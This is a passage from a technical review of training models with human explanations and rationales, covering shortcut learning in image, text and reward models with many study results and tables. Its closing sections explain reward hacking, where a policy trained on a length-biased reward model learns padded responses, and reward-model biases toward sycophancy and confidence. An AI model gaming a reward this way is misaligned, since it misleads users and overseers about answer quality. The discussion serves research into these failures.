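| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary, on data without the shortcut | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.17 |

Masked had the highest AUC on the shifted heart data, although its overlap was slightly lower than with ordinary training. ActDiff raised the AUC for pneumonia from 0.20 to 0.68, but its overlap fell. GradMask had the best overlap for pneumonia, but its AUC of 0.49 was no better than guessing. Across all runs, AUC and overlap rose together for the crosses but not for the X-rays.

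Viviano and colleagues offer two explanations. A network can learn a pattern from the marked region and then respond to similar patterns elsewhere. A shortcut can also lie inside the region, where the mask can't exclude it. For example, the way a centre takes and processes its X-rays may affect the whole image.

The study gives good reason to doubt that attribution maps alone can diagnose poor generalisation, but it is weaker evidence that the maps and generalisation are unrelated. The datasets were small and the shifts large, as Viviano and colleagues acknowledge. For pneumonia, no method produced an overlap above 0.17, so overlap could not vary much with AUC. For the heart task, the circle contained much more than the heart, so a high overlap mostly means that a network ignored the edges.

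Some of the differences in AUC may also have little to do with the masks. In an appendix, Viviano and colleagues used an automated search to try much smaller values of λ for ActDiff. On the shifted pneumonia data, the search selected a λ of about 10⁻¹², and the AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than with the original λ of 1.6. A penalty that small should barely affect training, so the gain may have come from other settings, such as the learning rate, which the search set almost 600 times lower than for ordinary training. Viviano and colleagues instead suspect that even a tiny penalty has a strong effect when the marked regions are small.

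The figures for the 2017 gradient penalty need similar caution. In both shifted tasks, the search selected the weakest penalty in its range, so the results are weak evidence of how a stronger penalty would perform.

### Three kinds of shortcut

In a test reported in 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues controlled both the shortcut and the evidence. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to identify the clothing. Each dataset had one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the top left corner, a background whose subject depended on the type of clothing, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the out-of-distribution test it matched in 10%, which is chance for ten classes.

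They trained a convolutional network from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer already trained on a large collection of photographs. They tested the four VisFIS objectives separately: showing only the clothing (sufficiency), hiding it (uncertainty), and penalizing attributions, here input gradients, in two ways (invariance and alignment).

Training on the clothing alone raised out-of-distribution accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. The two attribution objectives raised it by at most 1.6 points, but they increased the share of attribution that fell on the clothing by up to 14 points. Hiding the clothing rarely helped. Accuracy rose most where the shortcut was strong, since there is little to correct in a network that hardly uses one. The transformer showed the same general pattern, but its baseline was stronger, which left less room for improvement.

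Dembinsky and colleagues also measured, without relying on attributions, which evidence the networks used. They tested each network on images with only the clothing and on images with only the shortcut, then subtracted the second accuracy from the first to get its foreground preference. A network that scored 60% on clothing alone and 90% on the shortcut alone would have a preference of −30 points. Training on the clothing alone moved this preference towards the clothing when the shortcut was a square or a strongly predictive background. The attribution objectives had smaller and less consistent effects.

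Colour tints were harder to correct because they also covered the clothing. A network trained only on the foreground can still use the tint, and so can one whose attributions all fall on the clothing. The attribution objectives came closer to foreground-only training on these images, but mainly because foreground-only training did worse.

The benefits of the four objectives did not add up when all four were combined. The combination helped with some squares, but often reduced in-distribution accuracy more than single objectives did. Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge that they reused the settings they had chosen for each objective alone, which may have disadvantaged the combination.

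The experiment is good evidence that plausibility and behaviour can change separately, because every network received the same kind of mask and the researchers knew exactly what the shortcut was. It can't show how often this happens with natural shortcuts. The attribution objectives used only input gradients, so a penalty on another kind of attribution might work better.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, tried such a penalty. Their method divides an image into regions and scores a set of regions S as

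F(S) = p(y | S alone) + 1 − p(y | everything except S),

where p is the network's confidence in the correct class y. If the network is 80% confident when it sees only one region and 30% confident when that region is hidden, the region scores 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. The method ranks the regions by building up the set step by step. If the top region lies outside the annotator's mask, training lowers its score. A separate term limits how much other outside regions can add.

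Chen and colleagues included controls that received the same masks without an attribution penalty. Unlike a comparison with ordinary training, this helps separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of having masks. They report better accuracy and closer agreement with the masks. For most combinations of network and attribution method, the agreement also improved when they measured it with attributions not used in training. They don't treat this agreement as proof that the network relies on the marked regions.

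### Why faithfulness moved separately

Dembinsky and colleagues also measured whether training made the networks' explanations more faithful. Their test removes pixels in order of attribution, starting once with the highest scores and once with the lowest. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should change quickly when the highest-scoring pixels go first, and slowly when the lowest-scoring ones do. The score is

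Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³,

where n is the number of steps. Mᵢ is 1 if the network still makes its original prediction after i steps of removing the highest-scoring pixels, and 0 if not. Lᵢ is the same for the lowest-scoring pixels. The cubed factor gives early steps the most weight.

Suppose there are four steps, with weights of 1, 0.42, 0.13 and 0.02. One network relies entirely on a coloured square, which its explanation highlights. Removing the highest-scoring pixels changes the prediction at the first step, while removing the lowest-scoring ones changes it only at the last. The score is 1 + 0.42 + 0.13 = 1.55. Another network uses the whole coat, which its explanation highlights. Its prediction doesn't change at the first step because much of the coat is still visible, so its score is 0.42 + 0.13 = 0.55.

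Both explanations in this example are accurate, but the network that relies on the shortcut scores higher. The measure therefore depends partly on how concentrated the evidence is.

With backgrounds that matched the class 95% of the time, training the convolutional network on the clothing alone improved its OOD accuracy and foreground preference, but lowered the faithfulness score for all six attribution methods. With squares that matched the class equally often, the combined objective improved accuracy, foreground preference and plausibility, but faithfulness again fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training moved the explanation towards the clothing more than it moved the network's behaviour, which would mean that an explanation could look better while describing the network less accurately.

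### Goodhart's law applied to explanations

Dembinsky and colleagues connect their results to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a network trained only on labels produces attributions that match the masks, the match is some evidence that the network uses the marked features, but it is much weaker evidence if training rewarded the match.

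Checking with a different attribution method doesn't fully solve this. Dembinsky and colleagues trained with plain input gradients, and the gains in plausibility carried over well to two other gradient-based methods but less well to three methods that hide parts of the image and observe the effect. A developer who checks a network with a method similar to the one used in training may therefore see an improvement that would not appear with a more independent method.

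Goodhart's law can also apply to behavioural tests. Teney, Kafle and colleagues had already invoked it for VQA-CP, where researchers designed methods around the known reversal of the answers between training and test. High out-of-distribution accuracy on that dataset then became poor evidence of generalisation. Teney and colleagues therefore recommend testing on several kinds and degrees of shift.

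Dembinsky and colleagues leave open the possibility that attribution objectives are useful. They cite work by Talies and colleagues on locating crack tips, where the target explanations came from the stress field around the crack. Such a target describes the physical process that produced the data, whereas an outline of a coat only shows where the coat is.

### Choosing the penalty strength

Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each objective by its accuracy on the OOD test set, where the shortcut no longer predicted the class, and then reported accuracy on the same set. An appendix instead describes tuning on the validation set. Picking the best of five strengths on the test set somewhat inflates the reported gains, which matters most for an improvement as small as 1.6 points. A practitioner with no shortcut-free images could not choose the strength this way.

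Which objective looks best can also depend on the criterion used to select models. When Dembinsky and colleagues selected models for plausibility, faithfulness or foreground preference instead, different objectives could perform best, and improving on one criterion often didn't improve the others.

VQA-CP has no official validation set, so many researchers tuned their methods on its test set. Teney, Kafle and colleagues point out that this defeats the purpose of an out-of-distribution test, which is to simulate data whose distribution nobody knows in advance. It is worse than tuning on an ordinary test set, because the best settings for the test data may be very different from the best settings for the training data.

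Viviano and colleagues tested the methods without shifted validation data by giving the validation set the same shortcut as the training set. They fixed λ at 1 and kept the other settings from their original search. On the heart task, Masked still reached an AUC of 0.78 and GradMask 0.74, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training. On the pneumonia task, every method did worse than guessing, with a best AUC of 0.43.

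ActDiff's AUC for pneumonia fell from 0.68 to 0.33, although λ changed only from 1.6 to 1. The validation set also determined which of the 100 training epochs to keep, so it may have favoured an epoch at which the network relied heavily on the shortcut. A rule for setting λ without OOD data, such as the one Ross and colleagues proposed, would not solve that problem.

Research on domain generalisation studies models that must work in new environments. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) describes three ways to choose settings for these models. Developers can validate on held-out data from the training environments, on one training environment left out at a time, or on data from the test environment. The paper calls the last option an "oracle" and limits it to 20 attempts per method. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) treats the gap in test accuracy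 between oracle selection and ordinary validation as a measure of leaked test information. It recommends using several test environments, because settings are harder to fit to all of them at once.

According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), most of the gains reported on Colored MNIST, a set of digit images with colour as a shortcut, disappear when researchers don't use the test environment to choose settings. As a compromise, the paper's experiments include a separate validation environment where the shortcut is weaker than in training but stronger than in testing.

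Viviano and colleagues recommend taking validation data from a different environment, such as another hospital. The developer doesn't need to know what the shortcut is, only that it probably differs there. But a team that can get such data could also train on them. Ordinary training without masks reached an AUC of 0.93 when both imaging centres supplied equal shares of patients with and without enlarged hearts, while the best method that used masks reached 0.77 on the skewed data. The test sets also differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that collecting more balanced data, where possible, may help more than masks.

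## Evidence from language tasks

Text datasets also contain shortcuts. SNLI, the dataset behind e-SNLI, is used for natural language inference (NLI), in which a model must decide whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found many single words that correlate with one answer in the training pairs. For example, "sleeping" goes with contradictions and "outdoors" with sentences that follow from the first. (This is not the Ross of the 2017 gradient penalty.) Most tests of whether rationales help language models on new data have used NLI or reviews.

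### Matching attributions to highlighted words

Joshi, Chan and colleagues compared explanation penalties for text in *ER-Test* (2022), using three kinds of out-of-distribution (OOD) test. The first uses datasets from other sources. The team trained a language model on SST, a collection of short reviews of films, then tested it on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and longer film reviews. The second uses contrast sets, which are real test items that people have altered slightly to change their meaning, for instance from "big dog" to "small dog". The model gets credit only if it classifies the original and every altered version correctly. The third uses functional tests, which are sentences built from templates to check one ability at a time, such as handling negation or typing errors.

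The masks mark the relevant words, and the team tried six measures of disagreement between masks and attributions. The loosest penalizes a marked word only if it scores below the top unmarked word. If the marked word scores 0.6 and the top unmarked word scores 0.8, the penalty is (0.6/0.8 − 1)² ≈ 0.06. On reviews, the best measure overall was the average absolute difference between attributions and mask. The table gives accuracy with that measure, averaged over three runs. The last column is the share of IMDb reviews that the model classified correctly in both original and altered form.

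| Training | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | IMDb contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% | 73.9% |
| Gradient penalty, human highlights | 94.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% | 81.5% |
| Gradient penalty, word lists | 94.5% | 92.0% | 94.1% | 95.8% | 83.5% |
| Attention penalty, human highlights | 93.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% | 81.3% |

No penalty significantly improved accuracy on SST itself, so a developer who looked only at held-out reviews would have seen no benefit.

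In the word-list version, a program marked every word that appeared in published lists of sentiment words. This worked about as well as human highlights on the new review sets. Automatic rationales had likewise worked about as well as human ones for contrast documents in 2010. The word lists did less well on the functional tests, where only one setting had a lower average failure rate than training on labels alone. Accuracy on long film reviews also fell when a separate network produced the attributions, to as low as 74.7% depending on the measure of disagreement.

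The NLI results are harder to interpret. The team trained on e-SNLI and tested on MNLI, whose sentence pairs come from a wider range of writing and speech. The best penalty raised macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each answer) from 46.2% to 55.3%, but it slightly lowered the score on NLI contrast sets, from 16.8% to 16.2%.

*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) trained a model on e-SNLI that scored a weak 74.8% on MNLI without any explanation penalty. Adding penalties, including one for disagreeing with human highlights, lowered this to 74.1%. It also lowered accuracy on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, from 67.1% to 66.1%. Agreement between the model's chosen words and the human highlights rose from 0.25 to 0.79 on e-SNLI. The abstract reports significantly better accuracy on out-of-distribution data, but these figures don't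 support crediting the highlights. Accuracy on such data improved in only one case, from 76% to 78% on a sample of 50 pairs, which is one more correct answer.

### Whether models rely on the highlighted words

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, retested film reviews with 15 runs per method. *ER-Test* had used three, which was few given that its labels-only accuracy on long film reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. With 15 runs, an attention penalty raised average macro F1 by 2.1 points on those reviews and by less than a point on Yelp, IMDb and Amazon. Much of the improvement came from fewer runs going badly.

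Ferreira and colleagues then asked whether the models had come to rely more on the highlighted words. They checked each model with attribution methods that its training had not used, including DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through the whole network. They also trained models to solve

minimise L_label subject to L_explanation ≤ b,

where b is close to the lowest explanation loss that the model can reach when it ignores the labels. An ordinary penalty lets training settle for poor agreement with the highlights, but this constraint does not.

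In the table, "agreement" is the percentage chance that a highlighted word in a held-out SST review has a higher attribution than an unhighlighted word. "Rollout" combines attention weights from all layers, while "attention" uses only those from the last layer. The last three columns give macro F1.

| Training | Agreement, method used in training | Agreement, DecompX | SST | Long film reviews | Yelp |
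|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | – | 57.5 | 94.4% | 91.0% | 94.4% |
| Attention, penalty | 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
| Attention, constraint | 87.6 | 56.8 | 94.5% | 90.6% | 94.5% |
| Rollout, penalty | 28.7 | 57.4 | 94.1% | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| Rollout, constraint | 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1% | 89.6% | 92.4% |
| Gradient, penalty | 53.8 | 57.6 | 94.1% | 91.1% | 94.7% |
| Gradient, constraint | 81.5 | 64.8 | 91.6% | 75.8% | 89.0% |

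The attention penalty raised agreement for attention from 35.6 to 78.6 but left agreement for DecompX almost unchanged. The model had apparently satisfied the penalty in its last layer without changing which words it used. This is possible because earlier layers move information between words, so the last layer can attend to the position of "great" and still read information that came from elsewhere in the review.

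Only constraining rollout or gradients clearly made models rely more on the highlighted words, as measured by the other methods, and those models did worse on every review set. Agreement with the highlights also did not predict which runs would do well on new data.

This is good evidence that ordinary penalties do not improve results on film reviews by making models rely more on the highlighted words. In the image results, too, attributions often moved to the right place without a matching change in behaviour. The experiment is weaker evidence that relying on the right words does harm. The constraint was close to the strictest possible, so a moderate increase in reliance might still help. The SST highlights came from a heuristic and may have left out useful evidence. The study also covers only one task and one pre-trained model.

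### Rewriting a text to flip its label

People can change the evidence in a text instead of marking it. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied. The rewritten reviews had to be coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10", and another changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic".

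The table gives the accuracy of a recurrent neural network trained on 1,707 original reviews, their rewritten versions, or both.

| Training reviews | Original test reviews | Rewritten test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Rewritten | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

A network trained only on original reviews or only on rewritten ones did poorly on the other kind, so the rewritten reviews weren't simply better training data. Training on both worked well, although this also doubled the number of reviews. BERT, a pre-trained language model, did much better on rewritten reviews but not on rewritten natural language inference (NLI) pairs. When BERT was trained on original pairs, its accuracy was more than 30 points lower on pairs whose first sentence workers had rewritten.

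Kaushik and colleagues also trained a network on only the second sentence of each NLI pair, which should not be enough to answer. It was right on about 69% of the original pairs. When they trained it on original and rewritten pairs together, it did little better than guessing. The rewriting had therefore removed most of the clues to the answer in the second sentence alone.

The method works because any feature the editor leaves unchanged, such as the film's genre, appears once with each label. Let y be the original review's label, +1 or −1, and let x be the feature's value. The original review contributes yx to the correlation between feature and label, and the rewritten one contributes −yx. These cancel even if nobody has noticed that genre is a shortcut.

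But the same cancellation affects real evidence that the editor leaves unchanged. A reviewer may express enthusiasm both in an explicit verdict and in fond descriptions of scenes. An editor who avoids unnecessary changes may rewrite only the verdict, so the descriptions appear with both labels and stop predicting either. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) analyses this problem with a simple statistical model in which edits change only some of the features that should determine the label. The paper suggests that incomplete edits are common when editors rely on simple patterns.

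When two workers edited the same review to reverse its sentiment, both changed only 25.5% of the positions that at least one of them changed. The overlap fell from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. There are evidently many ways to reverse a long review, and each editor uses only some of them.

Larger edits might help, since they change more of the evidence. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to rewrite reviews loosely so that they expressed the opposite sentiment. They report better accuracy on both familiar and new kinds of sentiment data, and in some settings the rewrites worked better than human edits. But looser rewrites may also change incidental features, which could create new shortcuts.

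A program can alter an image's background, but text has no obvious equivalent, so people have had to do more of the work. In pilot studies, workers took about five minutes to rewrite a review, and the whole project cost $10,778.

### When a written explanation carries information

A written explanation can help only if it tells the model something it doesn't already know and can't work out from the labels. Hase and Bansal built an artificial task to vary these conditions. Each input is a sequence of 20 integers that begins with a code, such as 962, followed by a 1 or a 2. The explanation for code 962 is (962, 80, 40, 17, 27). If the second integer in the input is 1, the label depends on whether the input contains more 80s than 40s. If it is 2, the label depends on the 17s and 27s.

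The model never received an example's own explanation, because that could have given away the label. Instead, a search component found explanations from other training examples, and the model read them along with the new sequence. With 500 codes and ten training sequences for each, explanations raised accuracy from 62.2% to above 98%. Training on ten times as many labels without explanations raised it only to 87.1%. Explanations helped little when there were few codes, because the model could infer the rules from the labels. They also failed when the model couldn't identify the relevant ones. Removing the code from the input lowered accuracy from 98.6% to 54.7%.

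The most important result concerns a shortcut in one version of the training data, where the two pairs always agreed. If there were more 80s than 40s, there were also more 17s than 27s, so a model could count either pair. The test data did not have this link. Models trained on unrelated pairs scored above 99% on it, but models trained on pairs that always agreed scored only about 75%, which a model can reach without having learned which pair matters.

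Giving the model only the correct pair did not help. Accuracy was about 75% even when the two pairs had been unrelated in training. A person would understand that an explanation containing only 80 and 40 means "count these", but the model had to learn what explanations meant from the labels. When a shortcut predicts every training label, training on those labels doesn't favor the right interpretation over the wrong one. Explanations can therefore fail when the training data contain such a shortcut, which is when a developer most needs them.

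That conclusion may not hold for current language models, which can often follow a written instruction without learning its meaning from labelled examples. Hase and Bansal used RoBERTa, a much less capable model from 2019, and their explanations were lists of numbers. They also tried the search method on e-SNLI and two datasets about relations between people, places and things, without improvement on any of them.

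### Models that write explanations

Other models learn to produce an explanation alongside the label, which researchers call self-rationalisation. Ross and colleagues trained more than 700 models to test whether this reduces reliance on shortcuts. The models were from the T5, BART and GPT-2 families, with between 140 and 774 million parameters. They gave the label before the explanation, so the explanation could not serve as reasoning towards the answer. Any benefit had to come from how learning to explain changed the model.

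As a control, the team shuffled the explanations so that they no longer matched their examples. The table gives results for the largest BART model after training on 1,000 NLI examples, averaged over five runs. The last two columns show the change in percentage points compared with training on labels alone.

| Test | Labels only | Correct explanations | Shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 84.6% | +1.1 | −0.6 |
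| Pairs rewritten by people | 71.2% | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| HANS | 50.2% | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Pairs where the second sentence alone misleads | 73.7% | +1.6 | −1.8 |
| Pairs where shortcut words mislead | 73.8% | +2.0 | −2.5 |

Correct explanations helped a little on every test except HANS, where the model did no better than guessing with or without them. Shuffled explanations generally made results worse. This differs from the results for HINT and SCR, which improved just as much with random cues, and is closer to the result for VisFIS, which lost its gains when the masks were random.

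With more training data, explanations tended to increase reliance on shortcuts. Most of the BART and GPT-2 models did worse on the misleading pairs, with the largest BART model the exception. Within each model family, larger models generally benefited more or lost less. In the image tests, by contrast, explanation methods had helped stronger models less.

The kind of explanation also mattered. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, explanations of why the right answer was right raised the largest BART model's accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1. The second kind still lowered accuracy when cut to the maximum length of the first.

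Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, tested newer models on many more datasets. They trained over 700 versions of T5-Large and OLMo-7B to give a label and an explanation. The training examples came from e-SNLI, which has explanations written by people, or from e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations written by GPT-3. The 19 out-of-distribution datasets covered natural language inference, fact-checking and detecting unsupported claims in summaries.

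The choice of training data made a large difference. OLMo, trained on 128 examples per class, reached an average macro F1 of 63.2% with e-FEVER and 55.7% with e-SNLI. The gap was 6 points on NLI, 9 on fact-checking and 8.5 on summaries. The e-SNLI model did much better on its own test set, so accuracy on familiar data would have favored e-SNLI. Choosing examples by various quality measures had less effect than changing the dataset. Small training sets were often enough, and even T5 trained on all of e-SNLI averaged only 56.3%.

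These results don't show whether explanations improve accuracy, because every model was trained with them. Yang and colleagues also found that models that predicted labels more accurately tended to get higher automatic scores for their explanations. Part of that link comes from the method, which scored each explanation against the correct label, so an explanation defending a wrong answer would usually score badly.

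### Fewer labels or better accuracy under shift

Rationales can reduce the number of labels a model needs without making it less reliant on shortcuts. This may have happened in the 2007 film-review study. Ross and colleagues compared the two effects directly in NLI experiments and found that the correlation between the change in ordinary test accuracy and the change on a test for shortcuts was sometimes as low as 0.50. Explanations that improve ordinary accuracy therefore may not help as much on shifted data.

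The annotation-time experiment in *ER-Test* measured both effects under a fixed budget. Starting with 1,000 labelled film reviews, the team could pay crowd workers to label more reviews, to highlight evidence in the existing ones, or to do both on new reviews. Labelling took 141 seconds per review, highlighting 110, and doing both 263. (In the 2007 study, doing both at once had been faster than doing them separately.)

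On average across the review sets, 30 minutes of highlighting helped about as much as 24 hours of labelling. In other words, 16 highlighted reviews roughly matched 615 new labels, which seems too good to reflect only the information in the highlights. New labels lowered accuracy at first, perhaps because the new workers judged reviews differently from the original annotators. With 48 hours of work, labelling did better than highlighting on the IMDb contrast sets. The score was 71.8% with no extra work, 73.4% with highlights, 77.1% with labels and 78.7% with both.

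Adding more highlights didn't reliably help either. The table gives accuracy when the team highlighted a random share of the SST training reviews.

| Share of reviews highlighted | Yelp | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| 5% | 93.4% | 92.4% |
| 15% | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| 50% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| All | 94.6% | 95.5% |

Choosing the reviews carefully worked better than choosing at random. When the team highlighted the 5% of reviews in which even the highest attributions were low, accuracy on long film reviews reached 96.5%. Highlighting half the reviews under the same selection rule gave only 93.5%. If the gains came mainly from the information about the task in the highlights, adding more should not lower accuracy. Variation between runs may explain much of the pattern, since each figure is an average of only three runs.

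## Reasons in preference data and reward models

A preference label says even less than a class label. It records which of two responses a judge preferred, though the responses may differ in accuracy, tone, length and layout all at once. Developers use these labels to train a reward model r, which gives each response a score. The usual assumption is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

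Training adjusts the reward model r to make the recorded preferences likely, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The developer then trains another model, the policy, to write responses that score well, usually with a penalty for differing too much from its starting version. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### How a length shortcut fits the labels

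Suppose the responses in a preference dataset make one useful point every 50 words. In a typical pair, the chosen response makes six points in 300 words and the rejected one makes four points in 200. One reward model scores a response by counting its useful points, and another by counting its words and dividing by 50. Both score the chosen response 2 higher, so both give the label a probability of σ(2) = 0.88 and have a loss of 0.127. We therefore can't tell the models apart by testing them on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

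| Response | Useful points | Words | Score from counting points | Score from counting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen in the data | 6 | 300 | 6 | 6 |
| Rejected in the data | 4 | 200 | 4 | 4 |
| Better response | 8 | 400 | 8 | 8 |
| Padded response | 3 | 1,000 | 3 | 20 |

The data contain nothing like the padded response, but a policy trained on the word counter will learn to produce it, because training favours whatever scores highest. Researchers call this reward hacking. An image classifier that relies on a shortcut may be used for years before anyone shows it a cow on a beach, but optimising a policy against a reward model starts to produce the cases where its shortcut fails worst right away.

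### Shortcuts in current reward models

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen responses in real preference data. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five stylistic biases in reward models, including length and the number of paragraphs.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For school maths problems, they paired an incorrect answer with a correct one of similar length, then with a padded version of the correct one that averaged 477 words. The oldest model did no better than chance when the two answers were similar in length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were worse at choosing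 the correct answer when it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected. All five models also preferred confident wrong answers to hesitant wrong ones. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt.

Fein and colleagues reduced some of these biases after training. They took the average difference between the model's activations for long and short answers, scaled it to a direction p of length 1, and replaced each activation vector h with h − (p·h)p before calculating the reward. This reduced the biases about length, expressed doubt and the position of an answer. It worked less well on sycophancy (favouring responses that agree with the user) and on a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Dreyer and colleagues had used a similar direction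 to correct image classifiers, but with a penalty during further training.

Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when a developer penalises length, optimisation may shift to features correlated with length, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence. Length is sometimes a good reason to prefer a response. Two methods that weakened the link between length and reward also lowered overall accuracy, and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. A mask that marked length as irrelevant would therefore be wrong for some prompts. In a written reason, an annotator can explain that the longer response included a step the other left out.

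### Matching a judge's reasons to human ones

A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its reasons before giving a verdict, so a developer can check both. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, checked both using HelpSteer3, a preference dataset whose annotators had explained their choices. They used GPT-5 to split the explanations into separate, specific points, merging duplicates and dropping vague remarks. Their test set has 1,000 pairs of responses, with three to seven of these points for each pair.

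The judge lists its reasons in order of importance. Another language model then matches them to the human reasons and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a single broad remark can't earn credit for several. The average share of human reasons that the judge recovers is its "rationale consistency", which measures plausibility.

The best of 19 language models scored only about 40%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user asked for adverts of at most 100 characters, and both models chose the response the annotators preferred. o3 identified that the other response broke the limit and left out the product's name, and it matched three of the four human reasons. o3-mini matched none of them, and cited the emoji in the preferred response and the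 heading "Under 100 Characters" as strengths without checking the length of the adverts.

Wang and colleagues then trained generative reward models on the reasons. The reward for a judgment is its average precision multiplied by 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong:

reward = [Σₖ P(k)·m(k) / H] × correct.

Here H is the number of human reasons, m(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that match. If there are four human reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match, the precision is 1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second, so the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If the matches were third and fifth in the list instead, the reward would be (1/3 + 2/5)/4 = 0.18. The reward is zero in both cases if the verdict is wrong.

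The training program samples eight judgments of each pair of responses and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all eight verdicts are right, a reward for verdicts alone is the same for each, so the model learns nothing from them. The combined reward still favours the judgments with the best reasons. It may also favour long lists of reasons, because an extra reason at the end can raise the score and will rarely lower it. Wang and colleagues fixed the length of the list for testing but not for training.

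They tested the models on RM-Bench, which checks whether a judge can detect subtle errors despite differences in style, and JudgeBench, which has hard questions about knowledge and reasoning. Their larger model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 87.1% and 82.0%. The same model trained on verdicts alone scored 84.9% and 75.7%, so the margins were 2.2 and 6.3 points. (The text of the paper gives them as 3% and 7%.)

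Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 was 25% before training, 21% after training on verdicts alone and 37% after training on verdicts and reasons. On creative writing, which different annotators had judged, the figures were 24%, 17% and 25%, so training on reasons mostly prevented a decline there.

Training on verdicts alone also made the reasons vaguer. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, while training on both verdicts and reasons cut it to less than 0.1%. Part of that drop may come from the instructions for splitting up the human reasons, which kept only faults, so plain praise had little to match in them.

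The improved judge also produced a better policy. Wang and colleagues trained a policy with each version of the judge and tested both on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests. Scores on creative writing were 62.0% with the verdict-only judge and 69.1% with the judge trained on reasons. On the other prompts, they were 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

Wang and colleagues call right verdicts for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but in AI safety the term usually means that a model with its own goals behaves well during training because it expects this to serve those goals later. o3-mini's remarks about emoji are evidence of a shortcut or a careless explanation, and nothing in the experiments suggests such a strategy.

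### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, call the same problem "spurious correctness". In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the judge chooses the better, sympathetic response, but only because it has bullet points. They use another language model to compare the judge's reasons with a reference explanation, and measure the share of correct verdicts whose reasons fail the comparison.

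The judges RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B were about equally accurate on HelpSteer3 (74.7% and 74.1%), but RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Rewards rose steadily for two copies of the same policy, each trained with one of the judges. But on outside tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

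The R-Align method gives a judgment a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and the reasons pass the comparison, and 0 otherwise. The table shows results for two sizes of judge. The last column is the average score of the policy trained with each judge, over eight tests of maths, science, coding, instruction following and conversation. The policy averaged 53.9 before RLHF.

| Judge | Verdict accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons | Policy's average score |
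|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no further training | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdicts only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| 14B, no further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

R-Align outperformed verdict-only training by about two points at both sizes, but not on every test. With the 8B judge, the policy scored 26.9 on one instruction-following test, compared with 30.3 after verdict-only training.

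Lai and colleagues also report that a policy's average score correlated at 0.95 with the share of its judge's HelpSteer3 judgments in which both the verdict and the reasons were right, and at 0.37 with the judge's verdict accuracy alone. These correlations are based on only a handful of judges. They call the combined measure a "Fidelity Score", but it measures agreement with a reference explanation, which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

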